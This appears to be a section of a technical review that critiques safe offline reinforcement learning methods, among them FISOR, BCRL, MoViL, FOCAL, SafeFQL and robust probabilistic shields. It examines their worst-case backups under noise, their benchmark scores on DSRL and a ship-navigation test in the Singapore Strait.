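The supremum (sup) is the largest value that any allowed disturbance can produce, and the contraction proof applies to the operator that includes it. In training, the method fits Q by squared error to the same target that FISOR uses, which contains only the recorded next state, so the supremum appears in neither the target nor the loss. The learner could not compute it from the data either, because the tuples do not record the disturbance and the method has no model that could generate other disturbances.

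The fitted value is therefore the same outer average as in FISOR, taken over the disturbances in the log. If a disturbance pushes the car one metre outside its lane 2 per cent of the time and the car otherwise stays half a metre inside, the theoretical value is close to 1 and the fitted value is close to −0.47. The next stage of the method turns the fitted value into a cost for training the driving policy. Any negative value becomes a cost of zero, so the policy would receive no penalty for entering that state.

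A learner could partly restore the worst case by fitting Q with an expectile loss that favours high targets, while keeping the reversed loss for V. The Q expectile would then lean towards bad outcomes and the V expectile towards good actions. In the example, the fitted Q would be −0.27 at τ = 0.9 and 0.50 at τ = 0.99, so the learner would detect the danger only at τ = 0.99. The method works only for outcomes that appear in the log, and it gives more weight to measurement errors.

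### Intervals on transition probabilities

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) takes the worst case over transition probabilities instead of over next states. Its shield is a rule that removes risky actions before the policy is optimised. The shield is designed for problems with finitely many states, some marked as targets and others as unsafe.

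From N recorded uses of an action, they estimate the probability of each next state and put an interval of ±√(log(2/δ_T)/(2N)) around it. Here δ_T is the allowed chance that this one interval misses the true probability. They choose it so that all the intervals are correct together with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The shield then computes the highest worst-case probability of reaching the target without a violation:

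Q(s, a) = min over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′) V(s′), and V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a),

with V = 1 in targets and V = 0 in unsafe states. An action is allowed if Q(s, a) > 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk. Since V is a probability, averaging it over next states is the right operation.

This approach can cover an outcome that never appears in the data only because Galesloot and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are already known. After 50 crossings without a slide, the upper bound on the probability of a slide is still substantial, provided that slides are listed as a possible transition. Otherwise, the model sets that probability to zero, however large the dataset.

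The intervals are also wide. The table gives upper bounds on the risk of a fast crossing after various numbers of failure-free visits. The last two rows are for a model with 1,000 possible transitions, where all the bounds must hold simultaneously with 90 per cent confidence.

| Upper bound on the risk of a slide | 50 visits | 500 visits | 5,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| This action alone, 95% confidence | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
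| 1,000 transitions, exact binomial bound | 17% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 transitions, interval used by the shield | 31% | 10% | 3.1% |

The shield's interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the low variance of rare events, so its width shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of visits. Galesloot and colleagues chose this inequality for simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible. With θ = 0.01, the value they use in a Pacman maze, the crossing would need about 50,000 failure-free visits, compared with about 920 under the exact bound.

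If no action in a state passes, the shield allows those closest to the threshold. This keeps the policy running, but the main theorem does not cover such states. The theorem guarantees only that after any allowed action, the safest continuation succeeds with probability at least 1 − θ. The policy need not follow that continuation, so the theorem does not limit its total risk to θ. With θ = 0.2, the policy could take ten actions in a row that each carry a 15 per cent risk, and would then avoid a violation only about 20 per cent of the time. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same limitation, that a shield without memory may let the agent reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

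Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four small benchmarks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In the Pacman maze, the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies also missed the goal, and they took unsafe actions. With larger datasets, the shielded policies still earned more reward than the unshielded ones. The researchers inferred safety from reward, which is negative only in unsafe states, so these results do not directly show that violation probabilities stayed below θ.

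### When the log omits a cause

All of these intervals assume that recorded frequencies approach the probabilities that will hold when the policy is used. This assumption can fail if the drivers reacted to something that the sensors did not record. Suppose that the bridge is icy half the time, and that a fast crossing slides with probability 0.2 on ice and never on a dry surface. Drivers see the ice and cross fast on 90 per cent of dry occasions but only 10 per cent of icy ones. Only a tenth of the logged fast crossings are therefore on ice, and 2 per cent of all logged fast crossings end in a slide. A policy that cannot detect the ice and always crosses fast will slide on 10 per cent of trips, but collecting more data from these drivers would only narrow the interval around 2 per cent.

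Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, build a safety test for this situation. They add the number of remaining steps k to the state, freeze the state after a violation, and give a reward of 1 only if the episode ends without one. The value V(s, k) of a reference policy is then its probability of staying safe for the remaining k steps, and before the end of the episode the Bellman equation is

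Q(s, k, a) = E[V(s′, k − 1)].

The average uses the transition probabilities at deployment, with the hidden variable averaged out, instead of the frequencies in the log. There is no discounting, so distant violations count as much as immediate ones.

An action passes the test if Q(s, k, a) ≥ V(s, k), meaning it is at least as safe as the reference policy's average action. At least one action always passes, because the safest action cannot be worse than the average. If the agent takes only passing actions, the safe probability never falls in expectation from one step to the next. At the end of the episode it is 1 if no violation has occurred and 0 otherwise, so the chance of completing the episode safely is at least the reference policy's chance at the start. Unlike the shield, this test limits the total risk. But it needs a reference policy that is already safe enough, and errors of 0.01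 in comparing Q with V at each of ten steps can lower the safe probability by 0.1.

To estimate the deployment probabilities from the log, Jing and Nakahira use a mediator, a recorded variable through which the action has its entire effect. In the bridge example, this could be the van's actual speed, if a faulty speed control occasionally makes the van go fast after the driver chose to go slowly, regardless of ice. Among fast crossings, 2 per cent slide when the driver chose to go fast. When the driver chose to go slowly, the figure is 18 per cent, because drivers mostly make that choice on ice. Drivers make each choice half the time, so the corrected risk is

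0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10,

which is the true value. The correction, known as front-door adjustment, needs enough recordings of the speed-control fault to estimate the 18 per cent.

Jing and Nakahira apply this adjustment correctly to the value of the reference policy, but not to the value of a single action. Their formula for an action's value averages over the mediator but not over the actions that drivers might have chosen. By the law of total probability, the result is the log's uncorrected frequency for the current step, which is 2 per cent in the example. Averaging over the drivers' choices as well would fix this. The problem does not appear in their simulation of a car on a slippery road, because they give the controller an unbiased Q instead of estimating one from data. With that Q, the test keeps the car within its risk limit, while a controller based on the log's frequencies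 exceeds it.

The method also assumes that, given the observed state, the hidden variable is independent of its past values. Ice usually violates this assumption unless the observed state already reveals whether the road is icy, because a road that was icy a second ago is probably still icy.

### Correcting the threshold after training

A method can leave the backup and the fitted value unchanged and check how well the value predicts safety. *Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by counting errors on fresh examples. Its method, SafeFQL, first trains a safety value V and a policy, then looks for a threshold δ ≤ 0 such that the policy rarely causes a violation when it starts from a state with V(s) < δ.

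The procedure samples starting states from this region, runs the learned policy from each one, and counts the violations. With N starts and k violations, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i starts out of N. If there are no violations, this is the same bound as for the bridge crossings, about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. For example, 500 clean starts show that the failure rate is below 0.6 per cent. If too many starts fail, the procedure lowers δ and so shrinks the region.

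This bound does not depend on what the fitted value means or on whether the backup was valid. It also allows for random transitions if each run is an independent draw from the conditions at deployment. However, it limits the average failure rate over starting states, not the rate from each one. A failure rate of 1 per cent could mean a small risk from every start or a certain violation from one start in a hundred. The theorem as printed concludes only that the fitted value is negative for most states in the region, which is true by construction. The useful result is one line earlier in the proof, which states that the policy's actual worst violation is negative.

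The calibration also needs new runs of the learned policy, which a fixed dataset does not contain. These runs are easy to collect in a simulator, but on a real road each one could cause the accident that offline learning is meant to avoid. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, which covers the composition of the training set but not the behaviour of the resulting policy.

SafeFQL's backup target, max{h(s), γV(s′)}, causes a further difficulty. El-Hajj and colleagues use this form to preserve the sign of the value. Over an unlimited horizon, its exact solution is never negative, so with perfect training no state would satisfy V(s) < 0 and the region to calibrate would be empty. The method therefore relies on imperfect training to leave the values of safe states slightly below zero.

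In Tayal and colleagues' experiments, the correction was small. The threshold stayed at 0 in four of six simulated tasks and moved to −0.07 and −0.04 in the other two. One of the four was a boat on a river whose current depends only on position, so the boat's motion is deterministic.

Lowering the threshold helps only if dangerous states have higher fitted values than safe ones. On the icy bridge, 2 per cent of fast crossings from identical approaches end in a slide. These approaches all have the same fitted value, so no threshold can separate the trips that will slide from those that will not. Calibration can keep the bridge if the tolerated failure rate is 3 per cent, but at 1 per cent it has to drop all of any region consisting only of such approaches.

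## Controlled experiments with known noise or a known answer

When a learned policy breaks a safety limit, the cause may be an invalid backup, too little data or a poor fit, and the final score does not show which. Researchers can separate these causes in a simulator, where they can set the amount of noise and, if the system is small enough, compute the correct values to compare with the learned ones.

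### A grid world with a known optimum

Brahmanage and Kumar tested their budget method, BCRL, in a small grid world. The agent moves left, right, up or down and loses one unit of reward per step until it reaches the goal. It goes in the direction it chose with probability p and otherwise in one of the other three, so even a careful policy has a positive expected cost. They varied p under two cost limits and compared BCRL with the best CMDP policy, which linear programming can compute when the transition probabilities are known.

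BCRL met the cost limit at every noise level where any policy could. Its reward was slightly below the optimum, and the gap closed as p approached 1. Brahmanage and Kumar plot rewards and costs without giving numbers for individual noise levels, so "slightly" is their description.

They used linear programming both to compute the lowest achievable costs from the known model and to solve the problem with the added budget, so this test involved no learning from data. Their theorem guarantees that the policy meets the limit when the values are exact, so this part of the result mainly confirms the implementation. The only approximation is rounding the budget to the nearest of finitely many values. With steps of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, rounding up every time could add almost 5 to the expected total cost, but the curves suggest that the actual effect was much smaller.

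The reward result is more informative because the theorem does not bound how much reward BCRL gives up. But the gap may close only on this map and with these two limits. In the earlier two-town example, BCRL gives up the same reward whether the van reaches town A half the time or always, so removing the noise does not change the gap.

The plot also omits exact budget tracking, which in theory should break the limit under noise. The grid-world results therefore support the soft update but don't show that it was needed. Brahmanage and Kumar compared the two updates only on benchmark tasks, where they did not vary the noise.

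In a separate experiment, Brahmanage and Kumar tested the effect of wrong cost values by stopping the cost critic's training early on six simulated tasks. They measured the cost of the resulting policies, scaled so that 1 is the limit. With a fully trained critic, all six policies met the limit. With 20 per cent of the training, three exceeded it. Two of those three were for tasks in which a car drives in circles, where the cost rose from 0.50 to 2.79 and from 0.53 to 2.49. They call the effect minor, which is fair for the other four tasks but not for these two.

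In each training step, the target network moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current critic. If the values start near zero and the critic fits its targets perfectly, then at γ = 0.99 the value of a state with steady future costs takes about 20,000 steps, or 20 per cent of the training, to reach 63 per cent of its final level. A critic stopped at that point probably understates long-run costs by over a third, and such underestimates break the guarantee.

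### Learned safe sets without noise

Wang and Zhang learned from a fixed dataset, but their system was deterministic. They simulated a Dubins car, a standard vehicle model that drives at a constant speed, here 1, and can only steer. Its minimum turning radius is 1, and it must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. The state has only three dimensions, so they could compute the true safe set numerically on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points. They used this set only for evaluation.

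The dataset contains 200,000 transitions. Some trajectories start close to the obstacle, and the steering is random, either drawn uniformly or set to one of its limits. Wang and Zhang trained FISOR and their own method, MoViL, on these data. A third method, FVI, had access to the true dynamics and used a sign-preserving operator similar to the one El-Hajj and colleagues propose. The table gives averages over three training runs, each evaluated on 60,000 states. Intersection over union is the number of states that both the method and the reference label safe, divided by the number that at least one of them labels safe.

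| Method | Intersection over union | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI (known dynamics) | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

The task was easier than the first column suggests. The three measures together imply that only about a tenth of the test states were unsafe, so a classifier that accepted every state would score around 90 per cent. The second column matters most for safety, and FISOR did best on it and MoViL worst.

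FISOR's caution more likely comes from how its value function is fitted than from its zero threshold. Wang and Zhang attribute it to the threshold, which no longer marks the exact boundary once the backup includes discounting. But discounting can only lower the value, which makes unsafe states look safe, and FISOR judged safe states to be unsafe. The fit can raise the value instead, because the reversed expectile stays above the true minimum when few recorded actions are safe, and FISOR also uses the larger of two critics.

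MoViL's result agrees with its theorem on learning from data, which assumes deterministic transitions. If the errors in the estimated shares stayed within the theorem's limits, no unsafe state would remain in the set. The 0.42 per cent must therefore come from network errors beyond those limits or from inaccuracies in the reference grid. The data also suited the method, because a car close to the obstacle can often escape only by steering as hard as possible, and this dataset contains many more such actions than a log of ordinary driving would.

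The test covers only short horizons. A car heading straight for the centre of the obstacle can still turn away in time if it is at least 0.70 from its edge. If the car starts turning just after that point, it hits the obstacle about ten steps later. This is why MoViL's accuracy levelled off after about ten rounds. Over ten steps, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a signal by less than 10 per cent, so the experiment could not reveal the errors that discounting causes over hundreds of steps.

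### Two kinds of noise in network control

In *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026) varied the noise and trained on fixed datasets, but measured only reward. They simulated a mobile phone network with three base stations and five moving users. The learner adjusts the signal strength above which users connect to each station, and the reward is the users' average utility, which rises with their data rates.

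Users' movement makes the transitions random. In the less noisy setting, each user stays within a small area, while in the noisier one, users move across the whole map towards random destinations. Rayleigh fading adds a second source of noise by making signal strength fluctuate as it does when buildings block the direct path. In this simulation, fading changes the rewards but not the transitions.

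Three algorithms learned from 500 trajectories of a well-trained policy (the expert) and 500 of a partly trained one. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses an ordinary Bellman backup and lowers the values of unrecorded actions. The Decision Transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the recent past and a desired total reward, without a Bellman backup. The third, a hybrid, adds a critic that estimates the expected return of each action. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

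| Setting | CQL | Decision Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little movement | 94.6 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| Much movement | 84.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Much movement, half the expert data | 81.4 | 59.9 | 67.9 |
| Much movement and fading | 94.0 | 47.7 | 80.4 |

Helson and colleagues conclude that CQL is the most robust of the three. The evidence is clear only for part of this claim. Each score is an average over 30 test runs, and in the noisier settings single runs had standard deviations of 47 to 66 points. If the runs are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 13 points with movement alone and 17 with fading. CQL's lead of 3 points under movement could therefore easily be chance, and so could its lead of 14 points over the hybrid under fading. Its lead of 46 points over the Decision Transformer under fading is much harder to explain that way. (CQL's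 rise from 84.8 to 94.0 does not mean that fading helped it, because the last row is scaled to a different expert score.)

A plausible reason the Decision Transformer fails is that, when asked for a high return, it imitates trajectories that had one, and in a noisy environment some of these were merely lucky. A single network that applies an expectile to random transitions makes the same error. CQL instead fits an average over outcomes, as the ordinary Bellman equation requires.

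The two settings differed in more than noise. More movement took users to more places, so the dataset covered more states, and Helson and colleagues used different hyperparameters in each setting. The recorded state also omits the users' destinations. Because users walk in straight lines, past signal strengths help predict future ones. A sequence model can use those past values, while CQL sees only the present state.

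Their second test, a simulated moon landing with wind, has a similar complication. Two random numbers drawn at the start determine the wind for the whole flight, and the lander observes neither. The hybrid's score changed least, from 91.7 without wind to 91.6 with it. CQL's score fell from 101.2 to 96.9 but was still the highest, and the Decision Transformer's fell from 90.4 to 83.5.

Neither test had a safety cost or a constraint. The results are consistent with the proof that an ordinary expected-value backup remains valid under noise, but they provide no evidence about backups that contain a maximum. Average utility can also hide harm, because it may rise while one user loses the connection.

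### Reach-avoid certificates with noisy actions

Pan and colleagues tested a backup with a maximum under noise. Two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, had to reach a target without entering an unsafe region while Gaussian noise of 10 per cent disturbed their actions. Compared with the simpler recursion, the new operator raised the success rate from 32 to 94 per cent for the hopper and from 44 to 80 per cent for HalfCheetah.

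This improvement probably has little to do with noise, because the new operator also raised the success rate in two deterministic tasks, from 45 to 78 per cent in one and from 47 to 88 per cent in the other. Its denser training signal helps whether or not transitions are random.

On both noisy tasks, Pan and colleagues' method also had lower cumulative costs than the methods they compared it with, although they show these costs only in plots. The comparison was demanding for the constrained methods, because their cost limit was the average of the lowest costs that the new method had achieved over several runs. CPPO, one of these methods, limits the CVaR of costs, so even its worst outcomes had to stay within that limit. Pan and colleagues report that CPPO became far too cautious and often failed to reach the target, which is unsurprising under such a limit.

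These success rates are compatible with the certificate being a valid lower bound but do not confirm it, because a success rate of 94 per cent would satisfy the required probability of 0.5 even if the certificate were badly wrong. When Pan and colleagues varied the required probability for the hopper, the success rate was already high at a requirement of 0.1 and changed little up to 0.7. In practice, the requirement acted more like a weight on reaching the target than like a tolerated risk. A stricter test would use policies whose true success probability is close to the requirement.

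One comparison had a known answer. It used a small frozen lake where the true success probability could be calculated, and dividing by the compensation factor brought the estimate much closer to that probability. This test used the simpler recursion, whose exact value equals the success probability multiplied by the compensation factor. The division is therefore correct by definition, and the test shows only that both quantities can be estimated well. It does not check the bound for the new operator.

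All the robot experiments used online training, in which the current policy keeps producing new trajectories. The difference from offline training matters especially for the compensation factor, which depends on how long successful runs take. In a fixed dataset, those runs come from the behaviour policy. Suppose successful runs take 100 steps in the dataset but 50 under the learned policy, which succeeds half the time. At γ = 0.99, dividing by the factor computed from the dataset would give an estimated success probability of 0.83 instead of 0.50.

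### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the main prediction about worst-violation backups, that noise makes the result depend on where the average is taken in the backup. A direct test would train the same network on one offline dataset, change only the position of the average, and repeat this at several noise levels.

In the earlier four-state chain, the probability q of ending in the violating state was one half. The table gives the exact undiscounted values at the start as q varies.

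| Violation probability q | Expected worst violation | Average outside the maximum | Average inside the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three definitions agree in the first and last rows, where the outcome is certain. A deterministic test, such as the one with the Dubins car, therefore cannot distinguish them, however accurate its reference solution. The expected worst violation becomes positive when q exceeds 1/3, the outer average when q exceeds 1/2, and the inner average when q exceeds 0.6.

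The Dubins car would suit a larger version of this experiment. Researchers could add random steering errors and use the existing grid to compute each policy's true violation probability. To keep coverage constant, they should use the same recorded states and actions at every noise level and redraw only the next states. Otherwise, stronger noise would also spread the data over more states, as it did in the phone network. The comparison should include a critic that estimates the violation probability itself, because at q = 0.1 all three values in the table are clearly negative even though one trajectory in ten violates the constraint.

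## Benchmark scores and recorded real-world data

Most published evidence about these methods comes from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks. Researchers train on its fixed datasets and run the learned policy in the simulator. They do not vary the noise or know the correct values, so a score measures how well a whole method works but not whether its Bellman backup is valid.

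### Tasks, data and scoring

Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of the tasks. In 16 of them, a simple robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in circles, and incurs a cost for touching hazards or crossing boundaries. In the other five, a legged or swimming robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym adds eight tasks in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot follows a corridor or a circular track. The remaining nine are driving tasks from MetaDrive, with three levels of road difficulty and three traffic densities, where collisions and leaving the road incur costs.

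The DSRL data come from training online safe-learning algorithms under various cost limits, so each dataset mixes low-cost and high-cost trajectories. Returns are normalised so that 0 is the lowest in the dataset and 1 is the highest. The normalised cost is an episode's undiscounted total cost divided by the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1, so the criterion limits expected cost but still permits violations. For example, if each violating step has a cost of 1, a limit of 20 in a 1,000-step episode allows an average of one violation every 50 steps.

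### Where the randomness comes from

Brahmanage and Kumar describe Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym as stochastic and MetaDrive as deterministic, but they do not test this. The physics engines calculate each next state from the current one with fixed equations, so most transitions have only one outcome given the full state, including the positions of all objects. One exception occurs in some Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where a new goal appears at a random place after the robot reaches the old one. Much of the variation between episodes comes from the starting layout.

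The learner does not see the full state, however. A Safety-Gymnasium robot senses the nearest hazard in each direction but not a second one behind it. In MetaDrive, the car's sensors show where nearby vehicles are but not where they will turn. The same observation and action can therefore lead to different next observations, which a regression cannot distinguish from random transitions. By this standard, MetaDrive is not clearly less random than the other suites. Hidden information differs somewhat from noise, though, because a policy with memory could recover some of it, and because how often each hidden condition appears in the data depends on how the recorded policies behaved, as with the ice that drivers saw but sensors did not record.

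### Published scores

The table gives average normalised reward and cost for four methods. FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, uses the same safety backup as FISOR but trains a faster policy network. Each paper's evaluation used three training runs with 20 test episodes per run, and the BCRL paper's did so for each of three cost limits.

| Method | Tasks | Cost limits | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (reward / cost) | MetaDrive (reward / cost) |
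|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 38 | 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium; 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| MoViL | 17 | 10 | not tested | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.03 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium; 5 elsewhere | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |
| FISOR (2024) | 26 | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium; 5 elsewhere | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |

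All four methods had an average cost below the limit on every task they were tested on. When Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods in 2024, only FISOR achieved this. The four methods can't be ranked overall because their limits differed, but FOCAL and FISOR were tested on the same tasks with the same limits in the last two columns. FOCAL earned considerably more reward than FISOR in Bullet-Safety-Gym at a slightly higher cost, while in MetaDrive it earned about the same reward at almost three times the cost.

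Comparisons with older methods need care because papers reuse each other's numbers. On five tasks, Wang and Zhang list the same reward and cost for CPQ at a limit of 10 as Zheng and colleagues do at a limit of 5. For a drone flying in circles, both give a normalised cost of 1.29. At a limit of 5, that is a total cost of 6.45, which at a limit of 10 would normalise to 0.65 and count as safe. Many of the spreads that Keswani and colleagues print for older methods also match those in the BCRL paper to two decimal places, although the average costs and limits differ. This report therefore uses only FOCAL's own spreads below.

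Scores for the same method can also differ widely between papers. FISOR does not use the cost limit in training, so its unnormalised costs should be comparable across them. On MetaDrive's easy roads with dense traffic, its average cost per episode is 1.25 in the original FISOR paper and 12.6 in Wang and Zhang's.

### Why a mean below the limit cannot confirm zero violations

FISOR and MoViL are both designed to avoid every violation, but their published average costs are above zero on 19 of 26 and 12 of 17 tasks, respectively. FOCAL's average cost is above zero on 16 of 26 tasks. In one MetaDrive task, FOCAL has a normalised cost of 0.94, or 4.7 per episode, and still counts as safe. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures average cost rather than safety in every state, and they claim no state-wise guarantee.

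The average can even hide a policy that exceeds the limit. On CarGoal2, where a car-like robot drives to goals among hazards, FOCAL's normalised cost is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three training runs. Because costs cannot be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two costs close to zero. Someone who trained FOCAL only once could have deployed the policy that exceeds the limit.

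BCRL's theorem limits only expected cost, so single episodes may exceed the limit without contradicting it. Brahmanage and Kumar report cost spreads above 0.6 for BCRL on 13 of the 38 tasks, but do not define these spreads. If they are standard deviations, some of the underlying runs or episodes exceeded the limit of 1, because three or more values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.6.

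BCRL's scores also average over three cost limits. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 30 per episode whatever limit it is given. Its normalised costs at limits of 20, 40 and 80 are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.88. The policy would count as safe although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. A separate score for each limit would show the violation.

MoViL's very low costs are better evidence of safety, but they do not determine the violation probability. With a cost limit of 10, a normalised cost of 0.05 is 0.5 per episode, or 30 in total over the 60 test episodes. If each violating step costs 1, that total could come from one episode with 30 violating steps or 30 episodes with one each, so the share of episodes with a violation could be anywhere from 2 to 50 per cent. Even if none of the 60 episodes had a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the average violation probability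 of the three trained policies would be 4.9 per cent.

### What the scores can say about the proofs

In theory, BCRL with exact budget tracking can exceed the cost limit when transitions are random, and the soft update fixes this. Brahmanage and Kumar trained both versions on all 38 tasks. The following table uses their classification of the suites as stochastic or deterministic.

| Suite (described as) | Exact tracking (reward / cost) | Soft update (reward / cost) |
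|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (stochastic) | 0.36 / 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.57 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (stochastic) | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.67 |
| MetaDrive (deterministic) | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

The soft update did slightly better in the first two suites, as the theory suggests, but exact tracking also kept the average cost below the limit on every task. The benchmark therefore doesn't show the failure that motivated the soft update. Either the noise is too mild to cause that failure, or the policies stay far enough below the limit that the noise doesn't push the cost over it.

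The MetaDrive result is more surprising. With the same starting budget, the next budget under the soft update exceeds the one under exact tracking by

(c + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))/γ,

which is zero if transitions are deterministic and the critic is exact. The two versions should then behave identically. Instead, exact tracking earned more reward on eight of the nine tasks and the same on the ninth. This suggests that the critic has sizeable errors, that hidden information makes the transitions look random, or both.

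The comparison is also less direct because the two versions differ only in training. During a test episode, BCRL subtracts the cost so far from the limit, spreads the remainder evenly over the remaining steps and converts the result into a discounted budget, instead of applying the soft update. With a limit of 20, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the budget starts at 2. After 500 steps it is about 4 if the agent has incurred no cost, and about 1 if it has incurred 15. This form of exact tracking can correct for a critic that underestimates costs, which the soft update cannot, but it also lets lucky episodes use budget that unlucky ones may need. BCRL's theorem does not cover this rule, so its safe scores on all 38 tasks do not test the theorem.

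DSRL also cannot expose the main weakness of worst-violation backups under noise, because FISOR and FOCAL use a two-valued signal on it, and the position of the average makes no difference for such a signal. A method could put the average in the wrong place for a graded signal and still score well, even if the transitions were very noisy.

The same safety backup can produce both safe and unsafe policies, depending on how the method turns values into actions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's diffusion policy with a simpler Gaussian one on six tasks, the normalised cost rose above 1 on five of them. On CarGoal1, Keswani and colleagues changed only how widely FOCAL samples candidate actions. Its cost was 0.80 when the width depended on the estimated danger, but ranged from 1.36 to 1.63 across three fixed widths.

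Good scores can also depend on tuning that an offline learner could not do. Brahmanage and Kumar tuned BCRL's settings for each suite. On a task where a ball runs along a corridor, their chosen expectile for the cost critic gives a normalised cost of 0.07, while the next two values they tried give 3.09 and 3.79. An offline learner could not identify the safe setting from a fixed dataset without running the policies in the simulator.

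Their results for LSPC, an earlier method, show how much testing during training may help. When they trained LSPC for the benchmark's standard number of steps and took the final policy, it exceeded the limit on 18 of 38 tasks. Under its original protocol, which trains for longer, tests the policy every 20,000 steps and keeps the best one, it exceeded the limit on only one task, by 1 per cent. Longer training may explain part of the improvement. On a real road, each of those tests could cause an accident.

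MoViL's scores fit its theory better. Its recovery theorem assumes deterministic transitions, and most DSRL transitions are deterministic given the full state. Its results also changed little with the expectile parameter τ on two of the three tasks where Wang and Zhang varied it, as expected, because a calibration step removes its effect. However, much of the reward comes from the base policy, which imitates the best fifth of the recorded trajectories with a cost of at most 10. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, this policy alone earned more reward than the full method, with an average cost close to the limit. Adding the safety check lowered the cost. These results support using MoViL where noise is mild, but they do not show that its labels would work on the icy bridge.

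### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Of the four methods, BCRL has the most realistic test. Brahmanage and Kumar trained it on about two years of transponder records from cargo ships and tankers in the Singapore Strait. The dataset contains about 125,000 trajectories, totaling 14 million transitions at ten-second intervals.

In the test, one ship starts from a recorded position and follows the learned policy while the surrounding ships repeat their recorded movements. The policy's inputs are the recent positions, speeds and headings of its own ship and the ten nearest others. The reward is 100 for coming within 200 metres of the goal, and each step that brings the ship within 555 metres of another adds a cost of 1. The researchers chose the most congested fifth of the scenarios and ran 100 episodes for each of three training runs.

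| Policy | Success rate | Close-quarters rate | Average speed | Reported displacement from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded experts | 1.00 | 0.30 | 4.4 m/s | 0 m |
| BCRL | 0.88 | 0.26 | 3.7 m/s | 52 m |
| CAPS | 0.73 | 0.23 | 5.7 m/s | 87 m |
| LSPC | 0.23 | 0.17 | 8.5 m/s | 252 m |
| CCAC | 0.00 | 0.11 | 21.4 m/s | 371 m |

BCRL reached its goal more often than the other learned policies and stayed closest to the recorded paths. The close-quarters rate is the share of time steps within 555 metres of another ship, so a policy can lower it by sailing away from traffic and never arriving. CCAC has the lowest rate, but it never reached its goal and averaged 77 km/h, which is implausible for a tanker. CAPS, which switches between several policies according to the remaining budget, is a more serious competitor. It spent less time near other ships than BCRL but failed on more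 trips.

The improvement over the human captains is less certain. The difference between 0.30 and 0.26 is only slightly larger than BCRL's reported spread of 0.03, and the paper's table rounds the experts' rate to 0.3. BCRL also failed on 12 per cent of trips, while the experts completed all of theirs. Brahmanage and Kumar note that a close-quarters situation does not necessarily mean a collision was imminent, so the test does not measure the risk of collision. It does show that BCRL can imitate experts fairly well and may keep slightly more distance than they do.

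It also leaves out much of the randomness at sea. The records contain positions but no rudder or engine commands, so the researchers define each action as the change in position and heading over the next ten seconds. The action therefore determines the ship's own next position exactly and already includes any effect of wind or current. A real captain can set the rudder but cannot choose the resulting displacement. The other ships' intentions remain hidden from the policy, but their movements are fixed in any given scenario.

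Real captains react to each other, but the recorded ships' movements are fixed. If a recorded ship turned to avoid the expert, it makes the same turn in the test even if the learned policy has gone elsewhere, which could make the policy look safer or more dangerous than it is. The replay is more credible the closer the policy stays to the recorded path. BCRL's reported displacement of 52 metres is small compared with the 555-metre threshold, but the printed formula takes the square root of the summed squared distances before dividing by the number of steps. If the code does the same, 52 metres corresponds to a typical displacement of about 520 to 640 metres over 100 to 150 steps, and the replay is much less credible.

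### What recorded trajectories can show without deployment

Tests of safe offline methods on other recorded data are scarce. Zheng and colleagues cite DeepThermal, a 2022 system that uses offline reinforcement learning to improve combustion in thermal power stations, but that work predates FISOR and does not compare the safety backups discussed here.

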